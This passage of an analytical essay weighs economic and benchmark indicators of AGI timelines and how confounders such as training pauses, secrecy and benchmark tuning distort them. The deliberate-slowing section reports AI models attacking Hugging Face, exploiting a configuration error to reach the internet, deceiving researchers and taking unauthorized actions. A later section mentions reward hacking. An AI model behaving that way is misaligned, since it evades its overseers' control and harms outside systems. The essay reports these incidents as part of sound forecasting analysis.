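| Productivity | Up 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026 | Five weeks | Second-quarter growth went from 1.4% to 2.1% | Booms and recessions |
| GDP | Growing 4.3% a year, third quarter of 2026 | 30 days | 1.2 points on average, eventually | Trade, government spending and investment of every kind |

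The delay comes mainly from companies, which may take years to reorganise their work around AI. Statisticians publish most of these figures within weeks.

### Revenue

Revenue changes before jobs or growth because customers can start paying for a model on the day its developer releases it. It also changes while AI is still too small to affect national statistics. OpenAI's revenue run rate tripled in the year to August 2026, but the increase was less than 0.1% of America's yearly output of about $30 trillion. Revenue still lags behind the abilities of AI inside the companies that develop it, because they use new models themselves before selling them.

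The AI Futures Project links the leading AI company's revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index instead of to the calendar:

revenue = today's revenue × 10^(index points gained ÷ 15)

The 15 comes from past data, in which revenue grew tenfold for every 15 points. At the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measures, revenue would grow about 8.6-fold a year. If slower growth in computing power cut the gain to 8 points a year, it would grow about 3.4-fold. The formula gives absurd results when progress is very fast. If the best score rose by 29 points a year, as Anthropic's scores recently have, revenue would grow 86-fold, and OpenAI would be taking in over $3 trillion within a year.

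The forecasters also have doubts about the formula. Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year for several years, but they expect growth to slow soon and assume five- to sevenfold growth instead. They also warn that revenue might not keep rising exponentially with ability, even if companies' profit margins and the share of chips serving customers stayed constant.

To get a date from this trend, a forecaster has to know how much revenue an automated coder would bring in. In a discussion of its spring forecast, the AI Futures Project suggested watching for the moment when AI coding revenue was about to pass the combined income of all software engineers. But competition could push AI's price far below an engineer's salary. On METR's tasks, AI costs about 3% as much as a person. If software engineers worldwide earn $1 trillion a year, AI sold at cost would bring in only $30 billion for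 the same coding. Companies would probably respond by ordering more software, but revenue at the milestone could still be almost anywhere between $30 billion and $1 trillion. That range spans a factor of 33, which is nearly two years of growth at sixfold a year.

Sceptics reply that narrow AI can also earn a great deal. Coding assistants, customer-service agents and advertising might make an AI company as big as Amazon or Walmart, which each have annual sales of about $700 billion, without bringing it any closer to AGI. Extrapolating the revenue trend doesn't answer this objection. If OpenAI's revenue kept growing sixfold a year, it would exceed world output in about four and a half years, so growth has to slow, and the trend doesn't show whether AGI will arrive before it slows.

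Narrow AI would be a less convincing explanation if revenue approached what employers pay for remote work, which Erdil puts at $20 trillion a year. But this argument also depends on the price of AI. If AI sold for 3% of a human wage, doing every remote job would bring in only $600 billion a year, which a very successful narrow product might also earn.

Slow revenue growth is therefore more informative than fast growth. Someone who expects AI to take over coding by 2028 would struggle to explain flat AI revenue in 2027, unless prices had collapsed.

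### Adoption and jobs

The Census Bureau regularly asks American firms whether they use AI. A firm can answer yes whether one employee drafts emails with AI or AI handles every invoice, so the share of firms using AI is a poor measure of how much work AI does. The share of working hours in which people use AI is a better measure. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) puts it at 3.35% for 2024.

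Employers can stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, so young workers should feel the effects of AI early. In 2025 Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found a 13% relative fall in employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar fall in Denmark, but it was unrelated to whether firms had adopted generative AI. If AI had caused the fall, employment of young workers should have fallen more at firms that used it, so the Danish result suggests another cause. Karger and colleagues also cite research that found the overall mix of occupations broadly stable.

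The national totals show no surge in layoffs. American employers laid off or discharged 1.6 million people in September 2026, little changed from August, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). But a modest effect could easily go unnoticed. Each year the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) corrects its job count against tax records, and the correction for March 2025 removed about 0.9 million jobs from the count. If AI had eliminated 50,000 jobs a month for a year, the total loss of 600,000 would still have been smaller than that correction.

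### Productivity and the J-curve

Productivity, or output per hour of work, should rise once AI saves people time. The Tribune reports that it grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in US nonfarm businesses in the third quarter of 2026. BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gives the increase over the full year, a less erratic measure.

Productivity has grown 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. The faster period includes nearly three years before ChatGPT existed, which is a reason to doubt that AI caused the speedup.

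Individual workers often gain much more. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites studies in which AI raised productivity by 14–15% in customer support and by 26% in software development. But if AI helps with 3.35% of working hours and makes those hours 26% more productive, national productivity rises by only 0.9%, or less than half a percentage point a year over two years.

Measured productivity may even fall at first, during the slow retraining and reorganisation that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) that national statistics count the hours people spend on this work but leave out most of its value.

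Suppose a firm of 100 people makes $20 million worth of products a year, and ten of them spend a year reorganising it around AI. Output falls to $18 million for the same hours, so measured productivity drops by 10%. If the new system makes the firm 20% more productive than it was before the reorganisation, output then rises to $24 million, and measured productivity jumps by a third. On a graph, the fall and rise look roughly like a J.

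Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson calculated that, after allowing for this kind of investment in computers and software, American total factor productivity (output compared with labour and capital combined) was 15.9% higher at the end of 2017 than official figures showed. The J-curve is a good reason not to expect AI's benefits to show up immediately, but it is not evidence for short timelines, because companies could be reorganising around quite ordinary AI.

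### Growth figures that keep changing

GDP, the value of everything a country produces, is the broadest of these measures and the hardest to connect to AI. For example, building a data centre adds to GDP before anyone uses it.

The figures also change after publication. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA, 2015) describes a schedule of estimates 30, 60 and 90 days after each quarter, followed by annual revisions and a more thorough revision every five years. Its first estimate of GDP growth in the third quarter of 2026 was 3.4% a year. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised this to 4.3%.

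Software led the upward revision to investment, mainly because BLS had revised its software price figures, according to The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026). If software is cheaper than statisticians thought, the same spending counts as more output. AI could make such errors more common by changing what software costs and what it can do.

Because productivity depends on output, BLS will probably have to raise its third-quarter figure too.

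Revisions to growth estimates can be as large as the boost many economists expect from rapid AI progress, which is only about one percentage point. The average revision is 0.5 points between the first and second estimates, and 1.2 points between the first and the latest (BEA, 2023). Revisions seldom turn growth into recession, and BEA (2026) says that they are generally small and don't change the overall picture of the economy.

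Growth also varies a lot from quarter to quarter. It was 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026 and 4.3% in the third, and *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (Chinn, 2026) cites a forecast of 2.9% for the fourth.

### What economists expect from faster AI

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies, 25 AI policy specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They asked for forecasts of the American economy, first overall and then under three scenarios for what AI can do by 2030:

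- Under slow progress, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- Under moderate progress, it can handle almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- Under rapid progress, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and finishes research that would have taken years in months or even days.

The scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as people, without assuming that anyone uses it. On average, economists gave slow progress a 38.6% chance, moderate progress 47.4% and rapid progress 14%.

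For 2030, the median economist expected growth of 2.0% under slow progress, 2.6% under moderate progress and 3.3% under rapid progress. The table compares the groups, with the two kinds of AI expert combined. The 2030 figures are yearly averages for 2025–2029, and the 2050 figures are averages for 2045–2049.

| Group | 2030, overall | 2030, rapid progress | 2050, overall | 2050, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
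| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The 3.3% for 2030 is less surprising than it looks, because most of those five years would pass before AI reached the abilities in the rapid scenario. The 3.5% for 2050 is harder to understand, because by then AI would have been better than people at most tasks for well over a decade. The economists' most common explanation was slow and uneven adoption, and like Narayanan and Kapoor, they cited electricity as an example. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

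Respondents with the highest growth forecasts expected scientific breakthroughs to outweigh these obstacles, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the survey displayed historical data prominently, which may have encouraged cautious answers.

The researchers also divided the total variance in the economists' forecasts of growth in 2030 into four parts, shown in the table. Two parts come from individual economists' uncertainty about how fast AI will progress and about what the economy will do at a given level of AI. The other two come from disagreement between economists on the same questions.

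| | Uncertainty within each economist's forecast | Disagreement between economists |
|---|---|---|
| What the economy will do, given AI's progress | 78.7% | 16.1% |
| How fast AI will progress | 4.9% | 0.3% |

Disagreement about the economy was roughly 50 times as large as disagreement about AI. Knowing for certain whether AI progress would be rapid would remove only about 5% of the variance in growth forecasts. Likewise, knowing how fast the economy grew would reveal little about how fast AI had progressed.

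Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people disagree mainly about AI itself. The survey is evidence against this, but its scenarios combine software with robotics, so two economists who imagined rapid progress may have pictured different AI. Karger and colleagues think this had little effect, because people who departed from the scenario usually did so in the same way, imagining faster progress in software and slower progress in robotics.

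The sample may matter more. The middle half of the economists put the chance of rapid progress between 7% and 20%, so there was little disagreement about AI to measure. A sample split between people like Kokotajlo and people like Erdil would probably have shown much more.

Other forecasts in the survey separated the scenarios better than GDP did. Economists expected that by 2030 people would use generative AI in 8% of working hours under slow progress and 24.2% under rapid progress. They expected AI to consume 2.3% of American electricity under slow progress and 7.4% under rapid progress. Differences that large should be visible well before a one-point change in growth. But like other measures of adoption, they would be weak evidence for AGI.

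### How long growth would take to settle the question

The earlier calculation for time horizons also works for economic growth. Suppose growth is one percentage point higher if AI progresses rapidly, and varies by two points (one standard deviation) from year to year for unrelated reasons:

1. Each year of data adds 1² ÷ (2 × 2²) = 0.125 to the expected logarithm of the likelihood ratio.
2. A likelihood ratio of 20 requires a logarithm of about 3.0.
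3. The wait is therefore 3.0 ÷ 0.125, or 24 years.

The wait shrinks with the square of the difference in growth, so it is much shorter for people who expect a larger effect.

| Difference in growth | Comparison | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | Economists for 2050: rapid progress against overall forecast | 24 years |
| 1.3 points | Economists for 2030: rapid progress against slow | 14 years |
| 2.3 points | AI experts for 2050: rapid progress against overall forecast | 4.5 years |
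| 5 points | Growth of 7.5% against 2.5% | 1 year |

The two-point assumption is rough. *Reliability of the NIPA Estimates of U.S. Economic Activity* (Fixler and Grimm, 2005) gives a standard deviation of 2.4 points for quarterly growth between 1983 and 2002. If growth in each quarter were independent of the others, the standard deviation of yearly growth would be only 1.2 points, and the 24 years would fall to about nine. But recessions last several quarters, and the data exclude the financial crisis and the pandemic, so two points seems reasonable.

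Some people with short timelines expect AGI to raise economic growth by five percentage points or more. If they are right, one year of data would be enough to show the increase, but only once AGI was already in use across the economy.

### Nordhaus's tests

The economist William Nordhaus looked for earlier signs in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). He defines a singularity as a point after which growth accelerates sharply because of rapid improvements in computing and AI. Whether one can happen depends on how easily computing can replace other inputs. If a carmaker needs steel and mechanics however cheap computing becomes, the supply of both will limit how many cars it makes. But if computing can replace nearly everything, its share of the economy should increase as it gets cheaper, and growth should speed up.

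Nordhaus derived seven tests from this idea. Two gave results in the direction a singularity requires: capital's share of income was growing, and information technology was becoming a larger part of capital. The other five didn't. Productivity growth, for instance, had slowed when it should have been accelerating. He concluded that a singularity was not near, and that even the two favourable trends were too slow to produce one for many decades.

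Recent data allow a rough update of two of the tests. The Tribune reports that workers' share of business output fell to 53% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947, so capital's share has continued to grow. Automation could be the cause, but workers' share also falls when companies raise their profit margins. Productivity growth has recovered but is still below the nearly 3% a year that America reached between 1995 and 2005. That earlier acceleration came as computers and the internet spread, and it faded without leading to a singularity.

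Nordhaus's tests are more useful for judging forecasts of explosive economic growth than for judging AI timelines. An AI company could replace all its programmers with AI without noticeably changing any of his ratios.

### What flat productivity would show

As an illustration, suppose American productivity keeps growing at about 2% a year through 2028. A forecaster might think this 85% likely if timelines are short and 95% likely if they are long. If she starts with a 40% probability of short timelines, the steady growth lowers it to 37%. Growth above 4% a year over the same period would be much stronger evidence, in favor of short timelines. If she thought it ten times as likely under short timelines as under long ones, it would raise her probability from 40% to 87%.

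Flat productivity counts more heavily against the claim that AI is already doing a large share of the country's work, which would be hard to believe unless companies were spending heavily on reorganisation that the statistics miss. It also counts more heavily against the prediction that businesses would put AGI to use within months.

Unchanged productivity growth would mean something different after the milestone had passed. If an AI company replaced its programmers in 2028 and American productivity was still growing at 2% a year in 2035, that would be good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the economy absorbs AI slowly.

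## Confounding, and indicators that move together

A confounder is something other than the timeline that moves an indicator. For example, if a company pauses training for safety reasons, its models' scores may stop rising even though no technical limit prevents further gains. The table lists four confounders that affected the data in 2026.

| Confounder | Series it distorts most | Usual direction | Possible correction |
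|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate slowing | Training compute, benchmark scores, release dates | Down | Log the pauses, and compare companies that paused with those that didn't |
| Secrecy | Every series based on released models | Down, because the data are late | Date each model by when its training finished |
| Optimising for the measure | Benchmark scores and time horizons | Up | Use private or newly written tests |
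| Changed test conditions | Benchmark scores and time horizons | Either | Retest old models under the new conditions |

A growing distortion does more harm than a constant one, because most forecasts extend a trend. If every score is five points too high, the trend line is too high but its slope is still right.

### Deliberate slowing

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In response, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release and put its largest planned training run on hold, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company said its other research, training and products continued.

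OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after it stopped, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company didn't disclose this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so for three weeks outsiders could have attributed a lack of progress to a pause that had already ended.

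The two pauses lasted 25 days in total. If the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rises 15 points a year, a complete halt of that length would reduce the gain by about one point.

OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model ignored instructions and tried to deceive researchers in internal tests. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), so the public waited two to seven weeks longer than planned for OpenAI's next flagship model. That delay accounts for at most two points. Delays like these could explain poor results in one quarter, but not a whole year without improvement.

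Safeguards can slow progress after a pause ends. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the computing it monitors. If a company had to spend 20% more on all its training, it would fall about six weeks behind a trend of fivefold growth a year. Growth would then continue at the old rate, unless the safeguards kept getting more expensive.

Total computing power can hide a slowdown. On 7 August OpenAI further restricted work on Astra because the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, according to OpenAI, the chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but researchers assigned 17.2% more to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had used about a quarter of the chips in the work OpenAI analysed, and that the total fell by only about 2%. The computing power going to the best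 models is therefore a better sign of deliberate slowing than the total.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company also slowed down after its models broke into real computer systems during tests. It paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks and halted outside hacking tests of unreleased models, according to OODA Loop. Most of the training has since resumed. Halting tests slows progress and also removes data points. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing new features, according to Axios's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). That could slow revenue growth without affecting test scores.

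These pauses fell within the year in which METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. They can't explain the doubling, which might have been slightly larger without them.

### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

Because of this problem, the AI Futures Project now assumes the fastest technically feasible pace in its forecasts. Before August, its notes implied that its dates allowed for deliberate slowdowns, but some of its forecasters were not allowing for any. It considers the new approach more informative than trying to guess how much governments or companies might slow AI development.

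The assumption keeps a forecast about technology separate from one about politics, but it makes the forecast harder to test. If the leading companies paused for six months in 2027 and nobody had built a superhuman AI researcher by the end of the year, the forecast would be neither right nor wrong. Read strictly, the August condition has already failed, since OpenAI stopped some of its training for 25 days. In November, Lifland and colleagues instead assumed "no substantial deliberate slowdown", which allows short pauses but leaves open how long a substantial one would be.

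They could fix this by agreeing in advance to extend each deadline by the length of any pause at the leading company. That rule would be generous to the forecasters, because chips and ideas keep accumulating during a pause and progress may be faster afterwards.

The condition also affects which forecasts get tested, because people are more likely to slow AI down if it is advancing alarmingly fast. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, and the chance of a deliberate slowdown is 60% if progress is fast and 10% if it is slow. Fast progress then accounts for only 31% of the cases in which nobody intervenes. A forecaster who correctly gave fast progress a 50% chance would seem to have overestimated it, because slowdowns would have removed most of the cases in which progress was fast. With these numbers, a deliberate slowdown would be evidence of fast progress, with a likelihood ratio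 of 6.

These dates need to be converted before they can be compared with forecasts that include slowdowns, such as Metaculus's. If a slowdown has a 30% chance, and a milestone has a 60% chance of arriving by some date without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, the milestone's overall chance is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%, or 45%.

### Secrecy

Outsiders date a model by its release, but its developer may have been using it for months. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. A constant six-week lag would shift the public trend later without changing its slope.

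A growing lag makes progress look slower than it is. If the lag grew from six weeks to six months over a year, the public would see only about seven and a half months of progress that year. An index rising 15 points a year would seem to rise about 9. Scores would then jump if the company released everything it had been holding back.

METR corrected for this at Anthropic by including unreleased models, which raised the estimated speed-up from 1.7 to 1.9 times. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for 11 weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR accepted no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and METR could disclose that information had been removed and say whether the findings depended on it.

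A published series from every company would take less work than an investigation. According to thezvi in *AI #196*, OpenAI released figures in November showing how the perplexity of its models had improved over time and asked other companies to do the same. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as unsure about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. The figures come from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, so they don't capture later gains from reinforcement learning. Companies would also have to test their models on the same text for the numbers to be comparable.

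### Optimising for the measure

OpenAI proposed using perplexity to help pace AI development, but this could make perplexity less reliable as a measure. If a rule limited how fast perplexity could improve, companies would benefit from making their progress look slow. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people make it a target.

With benchmarks, companies have the opposite incentive. High scores attract customers, so developers train models on tasks like those in the tests, and scores can rise faster than usefulness. Models can also learn to get credit without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. Reward hacking is why METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol varied so widely.

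Tuning may also help explain why METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up fell when METR included other companies' models. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. If the second explanation is right, comparing companies' scores would partly measure how much each company had tuned its models to the benchmarks.

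To estimate the effect of tuning, researchers can write new questions that are as hard as the old ones. If a model scores 80% on a public test and 60% on new questions, about 20 points probably came from familiarity with the test. This gap makes the measured trend too steep only if it grows from one model to the next. METR could do the same with time horizons by keeping some of its long tasks private and replacing them regularly.

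### Changed test conditions

A model takes a test through a harness, the software that gives it the questions, stores its notes and carries out its actions. Switching from the neutral harness to one that used OpenAI's methods for managing the model's memory raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 62.7% to 99.9%. The ARC Prize Foundation published both scores on the same day. If a forecaster plotted the lower score for Astra and then a score of 99.9% for its successor on OpenAI's harness, the line would rise by 37 points even if the two models were equally good.

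OpenAI reported that an earlier model, GPT-5.6, scored higher on the same benchmark when two memory settings let it keep its previous reasoning and condense its long record of the game.

The higher score from the better harness is legitimate, since a customer could use the same settings, and it is a better guide to what AI can do with good software around it. The neutral harness is better for tracking how much the models themselves have improved. Before switching harnesses, a forecaster should rerun several older models on the new one so that the old and new parts of the series overlap.

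METR did this when it enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, and the new tasks made the trend steeper. In April, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the AI Futures Project listed the switch to METR's new tasks as one of four reasons. Correcting faulty questions can move a series in the same way.

### How much agreeing indicators are worth

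Several indicators that point the same way look like strong evidence. If five indicators each favour short timelines by a likelihood ratio of 3 and their errors are independent, the combined ratio is 3⁵, or 243. A forecaster who started with a 40% probability of short timelines would move to 99%.

But a single mistake could affect all five. For instance, they might all depend on models that companies had tuned to the same kind of test. A standard formula gives the number of independent indicators that would be worth as much as the correlated ones:

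effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of indicators and r is the correlation between the errors of any two of them. With five indicators and a correlation of 0.8, the effective number of indicators is 5 ÷ 4.2, or 1.19. The combined likelihood ratio is 3 to the power of 1.19, or about 3.7.

| Correlation between errors | Effective number of indicators | Combined likelihood ratio | Forecaster moves from 40% to |
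|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 243 | 99% |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 21 | 93% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 6.2 | 81% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 3.7 | 71% |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 67% |

The formula comes from averaging measurements. Independent errors tend to cancel out, so the average of five measurements has a fifth of the variance of a single measurement. An error that all the measurements share doesn't cancel, however many there are.

To apply it to likelihood ratios, we have to assume that the indicators are equally informative and give equally strong results, that every pair has the same correlation, and that the errors follow bell curves of the same shape under both views. Real indicators won't fit these assumptions exactly, and nobody seems to have measured the correlations between AI timeline indicators, so the results are only a rough guide.

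When two indicators move together, how much the second one adds depends on how correlated their errors are. Two thermometers both rise on a hot day, and the second is still useful. It adds little if both hang in the same sunny window, because the sun makes both read too high.

With a correlation of 0.8, the effective number cannot exceed 1.25, so even a hundred such indicators would have a combined ratio of only about 3.9. Adding one indicator whose errors are unrelated to those of the original five would raise the ratio from 3.7 to about 11. Looking for data that could be wrong for a different reason is therefore more useful than collecting more of the same kind. ECI scores and METR's time horizons both come from well-specified tests. Spending depends partly on how investors interpret those tests, and the figures for AI's share of research come from the companies themselves.

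### Three methods with nearly the same date

The AI Futures Project's August forecast is a good test of this reasoning. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that they felt "somewhat more confident" than before, partly because extrapolating time horizons, coding uplift and revenue gave similar dates for the automated coder. Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods had agreed "independently". He had guessed the inputs without working out the dates they implied, which the group calculated afterwards.

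Kokotajlo's fourth method was to compare real progress with the *AI 2027* scenario. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and by July they thought 75% was closer. Kokotajlo calculated that 75% would bring the automated coder in mid-2027, and 60% in early 2028. He made his forecast slightly more confident and moved it one month earlier. This method also depends on judgement, since the February estimate would have been 75% if they had averaged the individual predictions instead of the categories.

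Guessing the inputs first prevents a forecaster from deliberately steering the result. It is less effective against unconscious bias, because someone who already expects an automated coder in 2028 may find the inputs that lead there more plausible. The group admits this risk and says it tried not to look at results while choosing inputs, except that Lifland saw the simple uplift model's results before he set his own inputs for it.

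The methods share much more than their authors:

- All three estimate how much effective compute an automated coder needs, and the same model then forecasts when companies will have that much. If growth in compute slows early, all three dates move later.
- The uplift method uses surveys of Anthropic's staff, and the revenue method relies heavily on Anthropic's sales. Anthropic's models are also an important part of the recent time-horizon data.
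- The same people guess what level of each series would correspond to an automated coder. In April Kokotajlo cut the 80% time horizon he thought it would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If horizons double every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

If the methods' errors correlate at 0.8, three methods provide about as much information as 1.15 independent ones. With a typical error of 24 months each, averaging the three would reduce the error to 14 months if they were independent, but only to 22 months at that correlation. Kokotajlo's small increase in confidence therefore seems reasonable, but "independently" is too strong.

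Three months later the group found that its model had badly underestimated how much AI was speeding up AI research. The three methods shared that model, so their agreement gave no protection against a mistake in it.

The November update by Lifland and colleagues used six approaches to predict when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. Some of the inputs in the table are inferred from their descriptions.

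| Approach | Predicted date | Main input |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 | Recent pace of AI progress |
| Extend workers' reported uplift | Mid-2028 | Staff's estimates of their own productivity |
| Extend the levels of research automation | Late 2027 | Anthropic's automation figures |
| Extend the extra uplift from each ECI point | July or December 2027 | ECI scores, with staff estimates for the later date |
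| Tom Davidson's simple model | Some time in 2027 | Assumption that better software is enough to keep progress accelerating |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 | METR's study of Anthropic |

Five of the six dates fall in 2027, but most of the methods rely on data from Anthropic. If Anthropic's progress had really sped up by only 1.3 times, the low end of METR's range, several of these dates would move later together. A seventh method based on Anthropic's data would add little evidence. The same measurements from OpenAI or Google would add more, because anything unusual about Anthropic's models or staff wouldn't affect them.

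Agreement among forecasters can be misleading for the same reason. Zvi thinks many people who moved their dates earlier after METR's report should have done so months before, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described the same acceleration. But METR examined much of the internal evidence behind Anthropic's claims, so its report is best treated as a check on those claims rather than as wholly separate evidence. If ten forecasters then moved their dates because of the report, their agreement would show that they found it persuasive, but it wouldn't make the report's estimate more likely to be right.

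## What earlier lists of indicators got right and wrong

In January 2025 the software entrepreneur Steve Newman published *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, a list of signs that would suggest AGI was coming soon. He defined AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity, including any new jobs. He described the slowest and fastest paths to AGI he could defend, then based his indicators on differences between them that the public could see. Nearly two years later, most of the indicators can be checked.

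On Newman's slow path, good training data runs short and larger models bring smaller gains. AI gets better at self-contained problems with clear answers, but these make up only part of most jobs. Agents stay unreliable, and after 2030 pundits are still saying that this is the year they will take off. AI only about doubles the speed of researchers looking for the next breakthrough. By 2035, AI is as much a part of daily life as the smartphone, but society otherwise works much as before.

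On the fast path, companies train AI on data that other AI generates, so computing power can make up for shortages of both data and researchers. Breakthroughs let AI learn on the job and handle messy work, though Newman admitted he had no clear idea how. Agents have mixed success in 2025 and spread widely in 2026. Even on this path, he struggled to imagine AGI before the end of 2028.

The two paths look alike at first, with agents disappointing in 2025 and FrontierMath scores rising on both. Yet Newman listed superhuman FrontierMath scores as a possible sign of the fast path. The real test was 2026, when he expected "more or less all" of his indicators to show major progress if AGI was close.

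### Scoring Newman's list

The verdicts below are inferences from the evidence up to November 2026.

| Indicator | Expected on the fast path | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broader reasoning | Big gains in mathematics and coding, then in tasks without clear answers | Nearly full marks in mathematics, but METR found no AI-designed evaluation useful | Half met |
| Work outside the chat window | AI drafts a marketing campaign from a company's own files | No model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on its staff's real tasks | Not met |
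| Robustness | Fewer silly mistakes, more resistance to trickery | Reliability rose slowly in the Princeton tests, which didn't settle the question of trickery | Too vague |
| Adoption of agents | Widespread use on work lasting several hours | Rapid adoption by programmers | Met in programming |
| Long tasks in real use | People give AI longer and longer tasks | Programmers leave agents to work for many hours | Met in programming |
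| Use beyond early adopters | AI adapts to a job as a new employee would | Adoption grew, but Newman named no level | Too vague |
| Larger models | A broad leap from a bigger model, preferably by the end of 2025 | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Met late |
| Capital spending | Keeps growing geometrically | Up 84% in a year at four large companies | Met |
| Breakthroughs | At least one a year as important as reasoning models | None that outsiders know of | Apparently not met |

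On a strict reading, this record counts against AGI by about 2029, because far fewer than "more or less all" of the indicators have been met. It fits the view that AI will master checkable work well before it masters messy work.

Agents made dramatic but narrow progress. Wiblin recalls that in December 2025 programmers were showing off entire games and apps that Claude had built over 10 or 20 hours from one short prompt. By early February, nine months after its release, Claude Code was earning over $2.5 billion a year, according to the AI Futures Project. Agents for everyday errands did worse. OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025 with an animation of it booking a trip, but Lifland and Kokotajlo say such agents struggled to attract users.

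Newman thought AGI within three or four years would need about one breakthrough a year, probably including one that let AI keep learning. In August 2025, Greenblatt similarly thought that fully automating AI research before 2028 would probably take a breakthrough large enough to break the trend. As far as Wiblin can tell, agents then became useful without a breakthrough. Progress may run out unless one comes, Newman may have been wrong about what AI needs, or companies may have made breakthroughs that they keep secret.

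Newman considered the speed-up of AI research the most important indicator, but left it off the list because he doubted that outsiders could see it. METR's report has since given outsiders a rough figure for Anthropic, whose progress is about twice as fast as before. That resembles the twofold speed-up of researchers on Newman's slow path. He gave no year for that speed-up, so it's unclear which path reaching it in 2026 points to, but reaching it nine years before his slow scenario ends probably favours the fast one.

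### Grading a dated scenario

A forecaster can also write a detailed story of the next few years and later compare it with events. If events move more slowly than the story, she stretches the timeline for the rest of it to match. Lifland and Kokotajlo did this with *AI 2027* in February 2026. They rated the pace of progress on each of its numerical predictions for 2025, where 100% means on schedule and 50% means half as fast, and estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace.

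In the scenario, AI starts to improve itself rapidly at the beginning of 2027, 21 months after the scenario's publication in April 2025. At 65% of the pace, 21 months becomes 32, which moves the start to December 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the start to mid-2028.

The answer depends heavily on how the predictions are averaged and what they are compared with. The table repeats the simple calculation, which does not allow for slower growth.

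| Measure of pace | Pace | Rapid improvement starts |
|---|---|---|
| Average across categories, lowest version | 58% | April 2028 |
| Mean of individual predictions | 75% | August 2027 |
| Median of individual predictions | 84% | May 2027 |
| 80% time horizon, against the curve first published | 66% | December 2027 |
| 80% time horizon, against a central run of the original model | 104% | December 2026 |

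Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule, so averaging all 15 gives a faster pace than averaging the categories. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average the categories because they are less sure about what AI can do with a given amount of computing power than about how much computing power there will be. The two time-horizon rows use the same real data. The group's first published curve contained an error, and correcting it changes the forecast from too fast to slightly too slow.

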